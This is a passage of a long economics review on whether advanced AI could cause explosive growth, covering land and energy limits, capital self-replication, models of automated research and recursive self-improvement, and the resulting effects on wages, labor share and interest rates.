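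Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration first, because land's share starts so low. But they note that most estimates put σ for energy well below 1 over short periods and higher over long ones. They infer that natural resources have stayed cheap because advances in technology allowed people to use them more efficiently. A 5% share is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since explosive growth would require resource efficiency to improve much faster than it ever has, or substitution to be easier than it has been so far.

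### How much room the Earth has

Erdil and Besiroglu report that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold expansion. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate that the Earth intercepts about 8,600 times as much solar energy as people use, and that the sun emits 19 trillion times as much. The time until growth reaches any of these limits is inversely proportional to the growth rate. The table shows the years left if land and energy use grow in step with output.

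| Growth per year | All habitable land built on | All sunlight reaching Earth in use | The sun's whole output in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 212 | 458 | 1,544 |
| 10% | 44 | 95 | 321 |
| 30% | 16 | 35 | 117 |

Waste heat could become a problem sooner. Fusion and fossil fuels add heat that the planet must radiate away. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when this would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, but warming would become a problem well before then. By the same physics, if energy use rose to 60 times today's level and came from such sources, it would add about 1% to the heat the Earth absorbs and warm it by roughly 0.7°C, before any feedbacks. At 30% annual growth, energy use would reach that level in 16 years.

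More efficient use of land and energy would delay these dates, perhaps by a long time. Even so, explosive growth on Earth could last a decade or two but is very unlikely to last a century. Expanding into space wouldn't remove the limit, because spacecraft can't travel faster than light. The volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so the growth rate of the energy in it falls toward zero.

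### How fast factories can copy themselves

Factories also take time to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a blog post revised in May 2026, estimates how fast an automated economy could reproduce its own capital with today's production methods. It starts with official American tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, then adds how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. Growth is fastest when the economy reinvests everything and concentrates on making machines, with machinery rising from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to 20%. Each row of the table adds a constraint to the rows above it.

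| Constraint | Growth per year at today's factory hours | Growth per year with plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labor costs nothing | 84% | 134% |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 75% | 120% |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 67% | 101% |
| Equipment takes a month to install, buildings six months | 57% | 80% |
| Owners consume part of the output | 26% | 38% |

The post concludes that no combination of resource constraints and construction delays could bring growth down to the few percentage points that most economists expect from AI. That goes further than its calculation supports. The calculation lets every sector expand in proportion, so it leaves out essential inputs that can't expand, apart from an allowance for mining. It also assumes the economy has already shifted toward heavy industry, a change the post says would take several years. Building enough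 capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and a grid running on solar power and batteries would cut the maximum growth rate by over 40%.

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the supply of advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. The author replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. A small share is weak evidence that an input can expand quickly, as the example of land shows, but unlike land, chip factories can be built.

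The fastest precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak near 15%, while borrowing technology from richer countries. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that explosive growth, at 30% a year, is only twice that peak, and that AI would help to reach it. The input-output calculation suggests that this is physically possible, though growth falls slightly short of 30% in its most constrained case.

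### Nine objections and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and rate how likely each is to prevent it, given AI that can replace most or all human work.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | England's bans on exporting machinery failed to contain industrial technology |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | Land and energy use could grow about a hundredfold |
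| Automation takes many decades | Unlikely | The last tasks bring the largest gains, so growth bunches at the end |
| AI is too unreliable to use widely | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors in measured growth were small |
| Research proves harder than expected | Very unlikely | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
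| People prefer goods made by people | Very unlikely | Output could rise eightfold even if this covers a quarter of tasks and σ is one-third |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them let an economy produce its own labor |
| Physics limits production | Very unlikely | The limits are too far away |

They still consider explosive growth this century only about as likely as not, because many small risks add up. If, for illustration, each "unlikely" objection had a 10% chance of being decisive and each "very unlikely" one 3%, and they were independent, the chance that none was decisive would be 52%. But the objections overlap, since several require σ to be low, so the chance that they all fail is higher.

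The rating for scarce inputs is the least convincing. Growth sped up by a factor of about 30 after the invention of farming, until slow population growth became a new bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu treat that factor as the typical spacing between bottlenecks, which gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. They lower this to "unlikely" after finding plenty of spare land, energy and capital. But they could check only the bottlenecks they thought of, and the 40% was meant to allow for the others. Their overall estimate of even odds is more persuasive than the individual ratings, and is lower than the 65% Besiroglu gave in the Asterisk debate.

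### Why one simulation kept accelerating

*GATE* (2025), the simulation in which growth passes 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, combines most of these mechanisms. Investment pays for chips and for better hardware and software, the resulting computing power automates tasks and runs AI workers, and the extra output pays for more investment. With the default settings, σ across tasks is 0.6 and growth reaches 23% in 2027, a figure Epoch AI itself considers extremely unlikely. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate 50 to 70% of tasks.

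Epoch AI tried to slow growth in its simulation with three changes. It cut investors' expected returns to AI research by a factor of ten, because developers capture only part of the benefits. It made investors think there was a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. And it prevented workers who lost their tasks to AI from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. Growth also usually accelerated a lot when Epoch AI made tasks much harder to substitute for one another.

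None of these changes removes the cause of the acceleration, which is full automation. It always arrives in the simulation, even if investors in it doubt that it will. *GATE* also gives land and other fixed inputs a default income share of zero, though users can raise it to 30%. The runs are good evidence that friction before full automation doesn't cancel its effect, but they provide no evidence that full automation will happen and little evidence about scarcity afterward.

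Epoch AI recommends moderate confidence in its model, partly because critics find errors in both directions. The model leaves out robotics, slow adoption and market power, which makes its forecasts too high, and AI's effect on general research, which makes them too low. It also doesn't match current investment. Its ideal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the largest announced project. Assuming that investors expect lower returns and doubt full automation reduced initial investment only from 24% of world output to 15%. Epoch AI isn't sure why the gap is so large and takes it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. An error in the model explains the gap at least as well, and it would affect the other results too, because investment drives the rest of the simulation. Adding constraints until the output looked normal wouldn't fix this, because the output would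 then only reflect its builders' expectations.

### The case for a temporary boom

Samuel Hammond's essay *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) makes the best case against explosive growth. Hammond calls the AK model a "knife edge". If the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually stop growth, and if it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite. This is true when technology stands still, but with TFP growth of 1%, an exponent of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 20% and an exponent of 0.90 gives 10%. A small error in the exponent therefore changes the size of the acceleration a great deal but doesn't reverse its direction.

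Hammond also argues that adding workers runs into diminishing returns, as in Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrants keeps the value of an extra worker low. That happens when labor grows and other inputs don't. An automated economy would build factories along with its AI workers, so the example applies mainly to land and other things it couldn't build. His better evidence is that migrants from poor countries close at least 40% of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive. Technology and institutions therefore seem to do more to make countries rich than accumulated skills or capital. Doubling the number of workers and machines might double output without making anyone better off. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this objection, but people own AI workers, unlike migrants, and can consume what they produce.

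A third argument is that TFP growth slows over time. Hammond cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon suggesting that TFP rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If so, explosive growth can't last, but the decline would be slow. TFP growth that starts at 1% would take a century to fall to 0.5%, which in the land example would still support growth of 10% a year.

Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before growth settles down again, and doubts only that it could stay at 30%. So he and the modelers he criticizes agree on the direction. If machines can do all production work for much less than people cost, growth accelerates in every model here, whether land is unimportant, takes a steady 5% of income or eventually becomes essential. When the acceleration would start depends on the price of robots that don't exist yet. Its speed depends on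 how quickly those robots can build more of themselves, and published estimates of that ignore much of what slows real construction. How long the boom would last is the least certain, because it depends on how well technology can replace land and energy in an economy many times larger than any that economists have measured.

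## Automated research: the component on which models disagree most

In the models of automated production, machines multiply while technology usually improves at a fixed 1 or 2% a year. If machines also did the research, technology could improve faster. Trammell and Korinek think automating research alone is more likely than automating production either to change long-run growth only moderately or to make it explode. The outcome depends mainly on whether extra researchers can outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

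### Researchers and ideas

Most of these models use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and c a constant, then

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve technology twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only 41% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology level A halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can produce.

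Growth stays steady only if the rise in L^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β):

λ · growth of L = β · growth of A

growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of L

In the long run, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population, so progress depends on population growth and the ratio λ/β. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) puts the ratio at about 1/3 for the whole economy. If λ is 1, then β is 3, and each doubling of technology requires eight times as much research, as in Jones and Tonetti's calibration. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.33% a year.

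Actual progress has been faster because research has grown faster than the population. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the research share of American GDP starts at 3.5% in 2024 and rises by 2.8% a year. At that rate, research would take up all of GDP in about 120 years, so this source of growth has to run out.

### Machines in the laboratory

Suppose machines take over all research while production still needs people. Let L now be the population. Output is proportional to A · L, and the number of machines grows in line with output, so research effort is proportional to A · L too. The equation becomes

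growth rate of A = c · (A · L)^λ · A^(−β) = c · L^λ · A^(λ − β)

Better technology now pays for more machine researchers, which offsets part of the rising difficulty. Steady growth requires

growth of A = λ/(β − λ) · growth of L

If λ is 1 and β is 3, the fraction is 1/2, so automating every research job raises long-run growth only from one third to one half of the population growth rate. Progress still fades if the population stops growing.

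AI could also change the ratio λ/β. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as more people entered the profession. Correcting for this raises the ratio to about 3/5. The higher ratio may suit automated research better, because a company can run many copies of its best AI model. Long-run growth would then be 1.5 times population growth, which is a large increase but not an explosion.

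However, growth could be much faster for a while. Suppose technology was improving by 1% a year when AI multiplied research effort by ten, and effort then kept growing as before. The table compares two pairs of exponents that both fit Bloom and colleagues' ratio.

| | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.5, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology at the start | 10% | 3.2% |
| Growth after 10 years | 3.0% | 2.4% |
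| Technology after 10 years, compared with no AI | 49% higher | 19% higher |
| Technology in the long run, compared with no AI | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |

The ratio determines the size of the eventual gain but not how soon it arrives. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues' estimate can't show whether λ and β are both high or both low, so it leaves the next decade much less certain than the long run. A temporary boom could also have permanent effects if the extra research led to machines that could do all production work.

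### When output pays for research

Machines may also take over part of production. Let capital have an exponent α in production and an exponent ξ in research, and hold the population constant:

Y = A · K^α

growth rate of A = c · K^ξ · A^(−β)

Capital stays proportional to output, so K is proportional to A · K^α. Dividing both sides by K^α shows that K^(1−α) is proportional to A, which makes K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation gives

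growth rate of A = c · A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates without limit if the exponent on A is positive, which means

ξ/(1 − α) > β

Today α is about one-third, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1.5%. This increase is too small to overcome a β of 3, even with fully automated research, which makes ξ equal to λ. The table shows how high ξ would have to be as machines take over more of production. λ is set to 1 here, so ξ can't exceed 1.

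| Capital's exponent in production, α | ξ must exceed, if β = 3 | ξ must exceed, if β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 (impossible) | 0.44 |
| 2/3 | 1 (just out of reach) | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The bottom row shows the automated economy in which land earns 5% of income. Its growth settles at 20% a year if technology improves at a constant 1% a year, but keeps accelerating if research depends even slightly on machines. With fully automated research and a β of 3, growth would accelerate until land became scarce enough to earn more than one-third of income. Automating production therefore makes it far easier for research to cause explosive growth, even with Bloom and colleagues' pessimistic ratio.

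### Higher returns in software and chips

The economy-wide ratio averages very different industries. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it, which implies a λ/β of about 5 for semiconductors. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimate that the computing needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this efficiency, so λ/β is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research.

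A ratio above 1 reverses the earlier conclusion. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its computing power multiplied by its software efficiency, A. If the stock of chips is fixed, research effort grows in step with A, and progress depends on A^(λ − β). The table assumes λ is 1 and software efficiency is doubling every year when automation begins.

| λ/β | Software efficiency after five years, compared with the start |
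|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.8 times |
| 0.8 | 12 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 1.2 | 176 times |
| 1.5 | Infinite after 4.3 years |

As with Roodman's equation, some factor the model omits would have to stop the acceleration in the last row. Still, a modest change in one ratio can make the difference between a slowdown and an explosion, even with no additional chips.

These estimates leave out several things that helped researchers in the past. Chipmakers used advances from other industries. If those advances did not speed up along with chip research, five would be too high for chip research alone. AI developers used rapidly growing computing power to test ideas, so counting only people credits them with progress that the computers made possible.

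Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain how to correct for this. The return to research is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, with each input weighted by its share of spending. They also collect published estimates of the inputs. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power 3.3-fold, with a third of spending going to staff, the return is 0.8 when software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and 2.1 when it grows tenfold. Both rates of software efficiency growth come from published estimates, so we can't yet tell whether the return is above or below 1.

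Trammell and Korinek add that useful research may need information that only economic activity generates, such as records of what people learn on the job. A company could then run millions of very capable AI researchers and still have to wait for the economy to produce new information for them to study.

### Two models of the next few years

Chips and software also speed up research on each other. In 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek modeled such links as an innovation network. For each pair of technologies, they considered how much a 1% improvement in one increases the flow of new discoveries in the other, and they arranged these numbers in a matrix. Growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the links, is greater than 1.

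Links between technologies can turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips increases discoveries in the same technology by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. Growth in either technology would slow on its own, because 0.7 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1%, discoveries in each rise by 1.1%. Growth then accelerates because the dominant eigenvalue, 1.1, is greater than 1. Higher output can strengthen the network further by funding more chips and experiments.

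In the simulation by Davidson and his co-authors, the economy reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. A simpler model with one technology helps show what such an early date requires. If g is the technology's growth rate at the start and m is the amount by which the strength of the feedback exceeds 1, then

years until the singularity = 1/(m · g)

A technology already improving threefold a year, as some estimates suggest AI software is, needs an m of only 0.15 to get there in six years. One that improves by 1% a year needs an m of nearly 17, which no estimate supports. The early date therefore depends on fast-moving fields such as software and chips driving the whole process. It also requires that automation be extensive enough to push the feedback past the threshold, and that returns hold up while technology improves far beyond anything in the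 data.

Korinek also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, in which faster research adds almost nothing. In the extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. This is because the research budget in the model is a share of GDP, so AI increases research effort only as much as it increases GDP, however good it becomes at research itself. An extra 32% of research effort would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10% larger, but most of that gain would take decades to arrive.

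New ideas in that model also don't improve AI. Korinek and colleagues instead build the gains from self-improving AI into their assumptions about how productive AI becomes at each task, and they call their innovation effects a likely lower bound. Their small number therefore comes mostly from assumption, so it isn't evidence against an explosion. The six-year figure isn't a measurement either, because it depends on links whose future strength nobody has observed.

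### Does computing power limit research?

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If thinking becomes cheap but experiments don't, experiments may limit how fast research advances.

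*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research computing and human thinking at AI companies. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion. In their alternative model, σ is close to zero, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

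The two models differ in how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can test ideas on small AI models, a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments. If experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and those runs have also grown tenfold, the company can run no more experiments than before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed, because nobody has established how large the experiments need to be.

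Computing power matters even in a case between these extremes. The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress = labor^0.55 · computing power^0.45

With a fixed number of chips, the feedback through AI labor has only 55% of its full strength, so growth explodes only if λ/β is above 1.8, which is close to the top of the range for AI software. If a forecaster left out computing power, the threshold would be only 1.

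Tasks that only people can do may also limit research productivity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology both lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of research tasks that need people. If σ between research tasks is 0.5 and people do 20% of the work, measured by cost, unlimited copies of the same AI can make research at most five times as productive. More capable AI that cut that share to 5% would raise the limit to twenty times.

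### More research without faster growth

All these models assume that growth has stayed steady because researchers multiplied while ideas got harder to find. Other theories explain the same history differently. In one, research can't exceed a certain speed, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many scientists work on it. If technology now improves by 1.5% a year and the ceiling is 2%, an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise that rate by at most half a percentage point.

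Past data can't easily rule this out, since a λ and β that are both close to zero can produce the same ratio as larger values. But a ceiling for human researchers may not apply to machines. Trammell and Korinek note that adding human researchers means adding separate brains that exchange information slowly, while an AI company can build one larger system. Such a system might also consider combinations of ideas too large for any person to hold in mind. The ceiling would then rise with technology, though how fast is speculative.

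Theories of creative destruction start from inventors' incentives. An inventor earns profits only until someone else produces a better version. Suppose an invention costs $10 million to develop and earns $2 million a year. Ignoring interest, it must stay ahead of rivals for five years to pay for itself. If new inventions arrived every two years, most would lose money, and companies would cut back their research until inventions arrived every five years. Many of these theories already assume that research uses no labor, only capital, yet they don't predict explosive growth.

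Partial automation can even slow growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones give an example in which each invention takes two stages and AI speeds up only one. Success in the other stage then earns profits for a shorter time, so companies put less effort into it.

The obstacle this theory identifies doesn't apply in every case. If AI cut the cost of the $10 million invention to $2 million, one year ahead of rivals would be enough to recover the cost, and progress could speed up fivefold. Governments can also pay for research that no company would find profitable. Creative destruction is therefore a reason to expect less growth from automated research than the technology allows, but it doesn't show that growth would stay at its current rate.

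### Evidence from inside an AI company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence so far. METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main estimate, from an index that combines many tests, was a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

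The figure depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analyzing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

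A rough calculation from separate evidence gives a similar result. In July 2026 the METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that Anthropic's researchers had probably become more than twice as productive, based on a report that the company was producing eight times as much code as before. If coding had taken half their time, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives a productivity gain of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. Greenblatt's formula then implies that software progress sped up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or 1.8, with no extra computing power. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, since the amount of useful code may have grown less than eightfold.

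Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. If research labor and computing power both doubled relative to their earlier path, progress would double in Greenblatt's formula, but labor alone would have raised it by only 46%. On this accounting, AI's contribution falls below half. Tadepalli and METR could both be right in a sense, because AI may have caused the extra spending on chips. The distinction matters for forecasts because a company can copy software more easily than it can keep doubling its computing power.

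In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. But speed can double without the process being self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they think this figure is rising.

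At 9%, the feedback has 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each improvement then leads to further improvements that are 60%, 36%, about 22% of its size, and so on. Including the original improvement, the series adds up to 2.5 times its size, so a loop too weak to sustain itself could eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop. METR's estimate is well below that, so it is consistent with a loop this weak, but it is also consistent with one about to cross the threshold.

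A temporary spurt is also possible. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even reducing its computing needs to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up at first, then slow as the other process came to account for most of the computing power used. To tell a spurt from a self-sustaining acceleration, economists need to know which parts of AI research are improving and how much companies spend on each input. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

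## Wages, the labor share and interest rates

Growth models also predict what would happen to labor's share of income, interest rates and wages in an automated economy. The most robust prediction is that labor's share would fall, which follows from almost any model in which machines can replace people generally. A rise in interest rates is less certain. It is likely once growth is fast, but it may not happen beforehand. The direction of wages is the least certain, because small changes to the same models reverse it.

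### Labor's share of income

When machines are perfect substitutes for people, output is A·K + B·L and workers receive B·L of it. Their share is

B·L ÷ (A·K + B·L)

which falls toward zero as machines multiply and the number of people stays the same. Substitution doesn't have to be perfect. In the standard constant-elasticity formula,

capital's income ÷ labor's income = constant · (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

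When σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1, the exponent is positive, so capital's income outgrows labor's. The table starts with workers receiving two-thirds of income. The years in the table are based on capital growing by 15% a year.

| Capital compared with today | Years | Labor share, σ = 1.1 | Labor share, σ = 2 | Labor share, perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
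| 10 times | 16 | 62% | 39% | 17% |
| 100 times | 33 | 57% | 17% | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 49 | 52% | 6% | 0.2% |

The labor share falls in every column, but at very different speeds. If σ were only slightly above 1, workers would still receive half of all income after two generations of very rapid investment.

The prediction requires machines that can replace people in all essential work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares that case with one in which AI remains a tool that people operate. If AI is only a tool and keeps getting more plentiful, AI's own share of income goes to zero and people keep theirs. If AI can do all essential work alone, labor's share goes to zero, and the income goes mainly to chips and robots rather than to software. AI needs chips and robots to act, and their supply grows more slowly than AI's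 abilities.

One exception is an economy where machines build machines without human labor but consumer industries still follow the Cobb-Douglas formula. Workers then keep a constant share of those industries' income, however fast the economy grows. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, to be exactly 1. But over a few decades, a σ of 1.1 gives nearly the same result, so the exception is relevant even if σ is only close to 1.

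Another exception is work that customers value because a person does it. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's examples of childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. If people always spent 10% of their income on services that only human labor can provide, labor's share could never fall below 10%, and total wages would grow as fast as output. But spending on these services might grow more slowly than income. After cars replaced horses for most purposes, horses' share of total spending became tiny, though people still spend a substantial amount on them. Economic theory doesn't show whether spending on human services would follow the same pattern.

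Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the same conclusion about the labor share without choosing a particular production function. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and that this power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which can stay fixed without holding growth back. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. People may also keep some supplementary work, but only where their wages are lower than the cost of automating it.

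Therefore, no one earns more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. Labor's share of income can't exceed the share of the economy's total computing power that human brains provide. Trammell and Korinek estimate 10 million virtual researchers for early 2026, or about one for every 800 people. If AI could already do all work as efficiently as a brain, and chip capacity kept doubling every ten months, the limit on labor's share would fall to 50% in about eight years and to roughly 0.1% in another eight. Restrepo cites estimates of the brain's computing power up to a thousand times the figure used here. The highest would delay both dates by about eight years.

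Restrepo rejects the exception for human services. He argues that enough computing could make up for any lack of human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. The example is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a wedding, a football match or a confession, where a human participant may be what people want. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call such work "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

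### Why wages could go either way

The average wage is labor's share multiplied by output per worker. If the share fell from 60% to 6%, wages would still rise as long as output per worker grew more than tenfold. Whether output per worker would grow that much depends on which other inputs are scarce.

With only capital and labor, extra capital can't lower the average wage. Let R be the return on a unit of capital and w the wage. Under constant returns to scale, these payments use up all output:

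Y = R·K + w·L

An extra unit of capital adds R to output, and its owner receives R. Everyone else's payments must therefore sum to the same amount as before:

K · (change in R) + L · (change in w) = 0

More capital never raises the return on capital, so it never lowers the wage. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, more capital changes neither the return nor the wage. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once the economy has built enough capital for everyone. Immigrants with different skills raise the total pay of existing workers, though the workers who compete with them most directly may earn less.

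A fixed input such as land changes this result. Let X be the combined output of people and machines, and let f be the share of income that goes to the fixed input. If people's own productivity doesn't change, Trammell and Korinek's formulas imply

wage = constant · X^(1/σ − f)

Adding machines raises the wage insofar as they complement people (measured by 1/σ) and lowers it insofar as they crowd the land (measured by f). The table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in capital.

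| Case | Output | Wage | Labor share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2, no land | 16 times | 4 times | 67% → 17% |
| Perfect substitutes, no land | 34 times | Unchanged | 67% → 2% |
| Perfect substitutes, land earns 5% | 29 times | 16% lower | 63% → 2% |

Wages rise if σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and people, is below 1/f, where f is land's share of income. If that share is 5%, wages fall only when σ is above 20, which would make machines almost perfect substitutes for people. Even then wages would fall slowly, and technology that made people and land more productive could offset the decline. But if land were as scarce as in a farming economy and earned 30% of income, wages would fall at any σ above 3.3.

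*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) has a similar threshold. Its model separates AI capital from ordinary equipment, and more AI raises wages if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is below 1/α, where α is equipment's share of income. Wabenga Yango sets α at 0.33, so the threshold is about 3. For example, if the effective stock of AI starts equal to the amount of labor and then grows tenfold while equipment stays fixed, wages rise by 28% at an elasticity of 2 but fall by 32% at an elasticity of 10.

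Equipment has the role that land has in the previous formula, except that firms can build more of it. If they built enough to keep up with output, the threshold would disappear and wages would rise at any finite elasticity. The reversal therefore describes a period when AI grows faster than the buildings and machines that people use.

Wabenga Yango considers a reversal empirically implausible, because even high estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor reach only about 1.3. He acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce, and the estimates he relies on are based on machines that couldn't do most human work.

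Wages can also fall without any scarcity of land, if capital leaves the work that people do. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two sectors. One uses only robots, and a unit of capital there produces A. The other combines people with equipment. Owners move capital between the sectors until it earns A in both. If equipment's exponent is one-third,

wage = constant · B ÷ √A

where B is the productivity of labor. If robots become four times as productive, wages halve. Owners need a return four times as high on the equipment they rent to human workers, so they provide only an eighth as much of it. Wages rise only if B grows more than half as fast as A. With robots improving by 20% a year, human work would have to improve by more than 10% a year.

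This is consistent with the rule that more capital can't lower wages, which applies when capital becomes more plentiful or more productive in all its uses. Here only robots improve, which makes equipment for people more expensive to use.

### Rising wages, then a collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines take over tasks in order of how much computing they require. Up to a point this raises wages, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks. But as the number of remaining tasks shrinks, more people compete to do each one. Workers keep a wage premium over machines only while

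K/L > automated share of tasks ÷ remaining share of tasks

If this fails, there are more people than the remaining tasks require. Some have to do work that machines also do, and everyone's wage falls to the rental price of a machine. The table uses their calibration, in which σ across tasks is 0.5, 61% of tasks are automated at the start and the initial wage is 1.40.

| Automated share of tasks | Wage if capital stays the same | Capital needed to keep the wage at 1.40 |
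|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | Today's amount |
| 70% | 1.17 | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 0.50 | 3.5 times |
| 95% | 0.50 | 7.2 times |
| 100% | 0.50 | No amount is enough |

Faster automation therefore raises wage growth only as long as investment keeps pace. In the calibration, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run if some tasks always remain for workers. Wages then grow by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and by 18% if they take over 9%. Wage growth falls to 6% if machines take over 15% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages collapse if they take over more than 18%.

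Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation. If automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. In another scenario, AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail of tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labor scarce. Adding a fixed input that earns 10% of income makes wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow.

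The rise and fall in wages are more reliable than the final wage of 0.50, which past data can't determine. The simulations also hold general productivity constant. If it grew, wages after the collapse would rise in proportion, regaining their starting level after about 52 years of 2% annual growth or 11 years of 10% growth. Automated research could therefore shorten the collapse from most of a career to about a decade.

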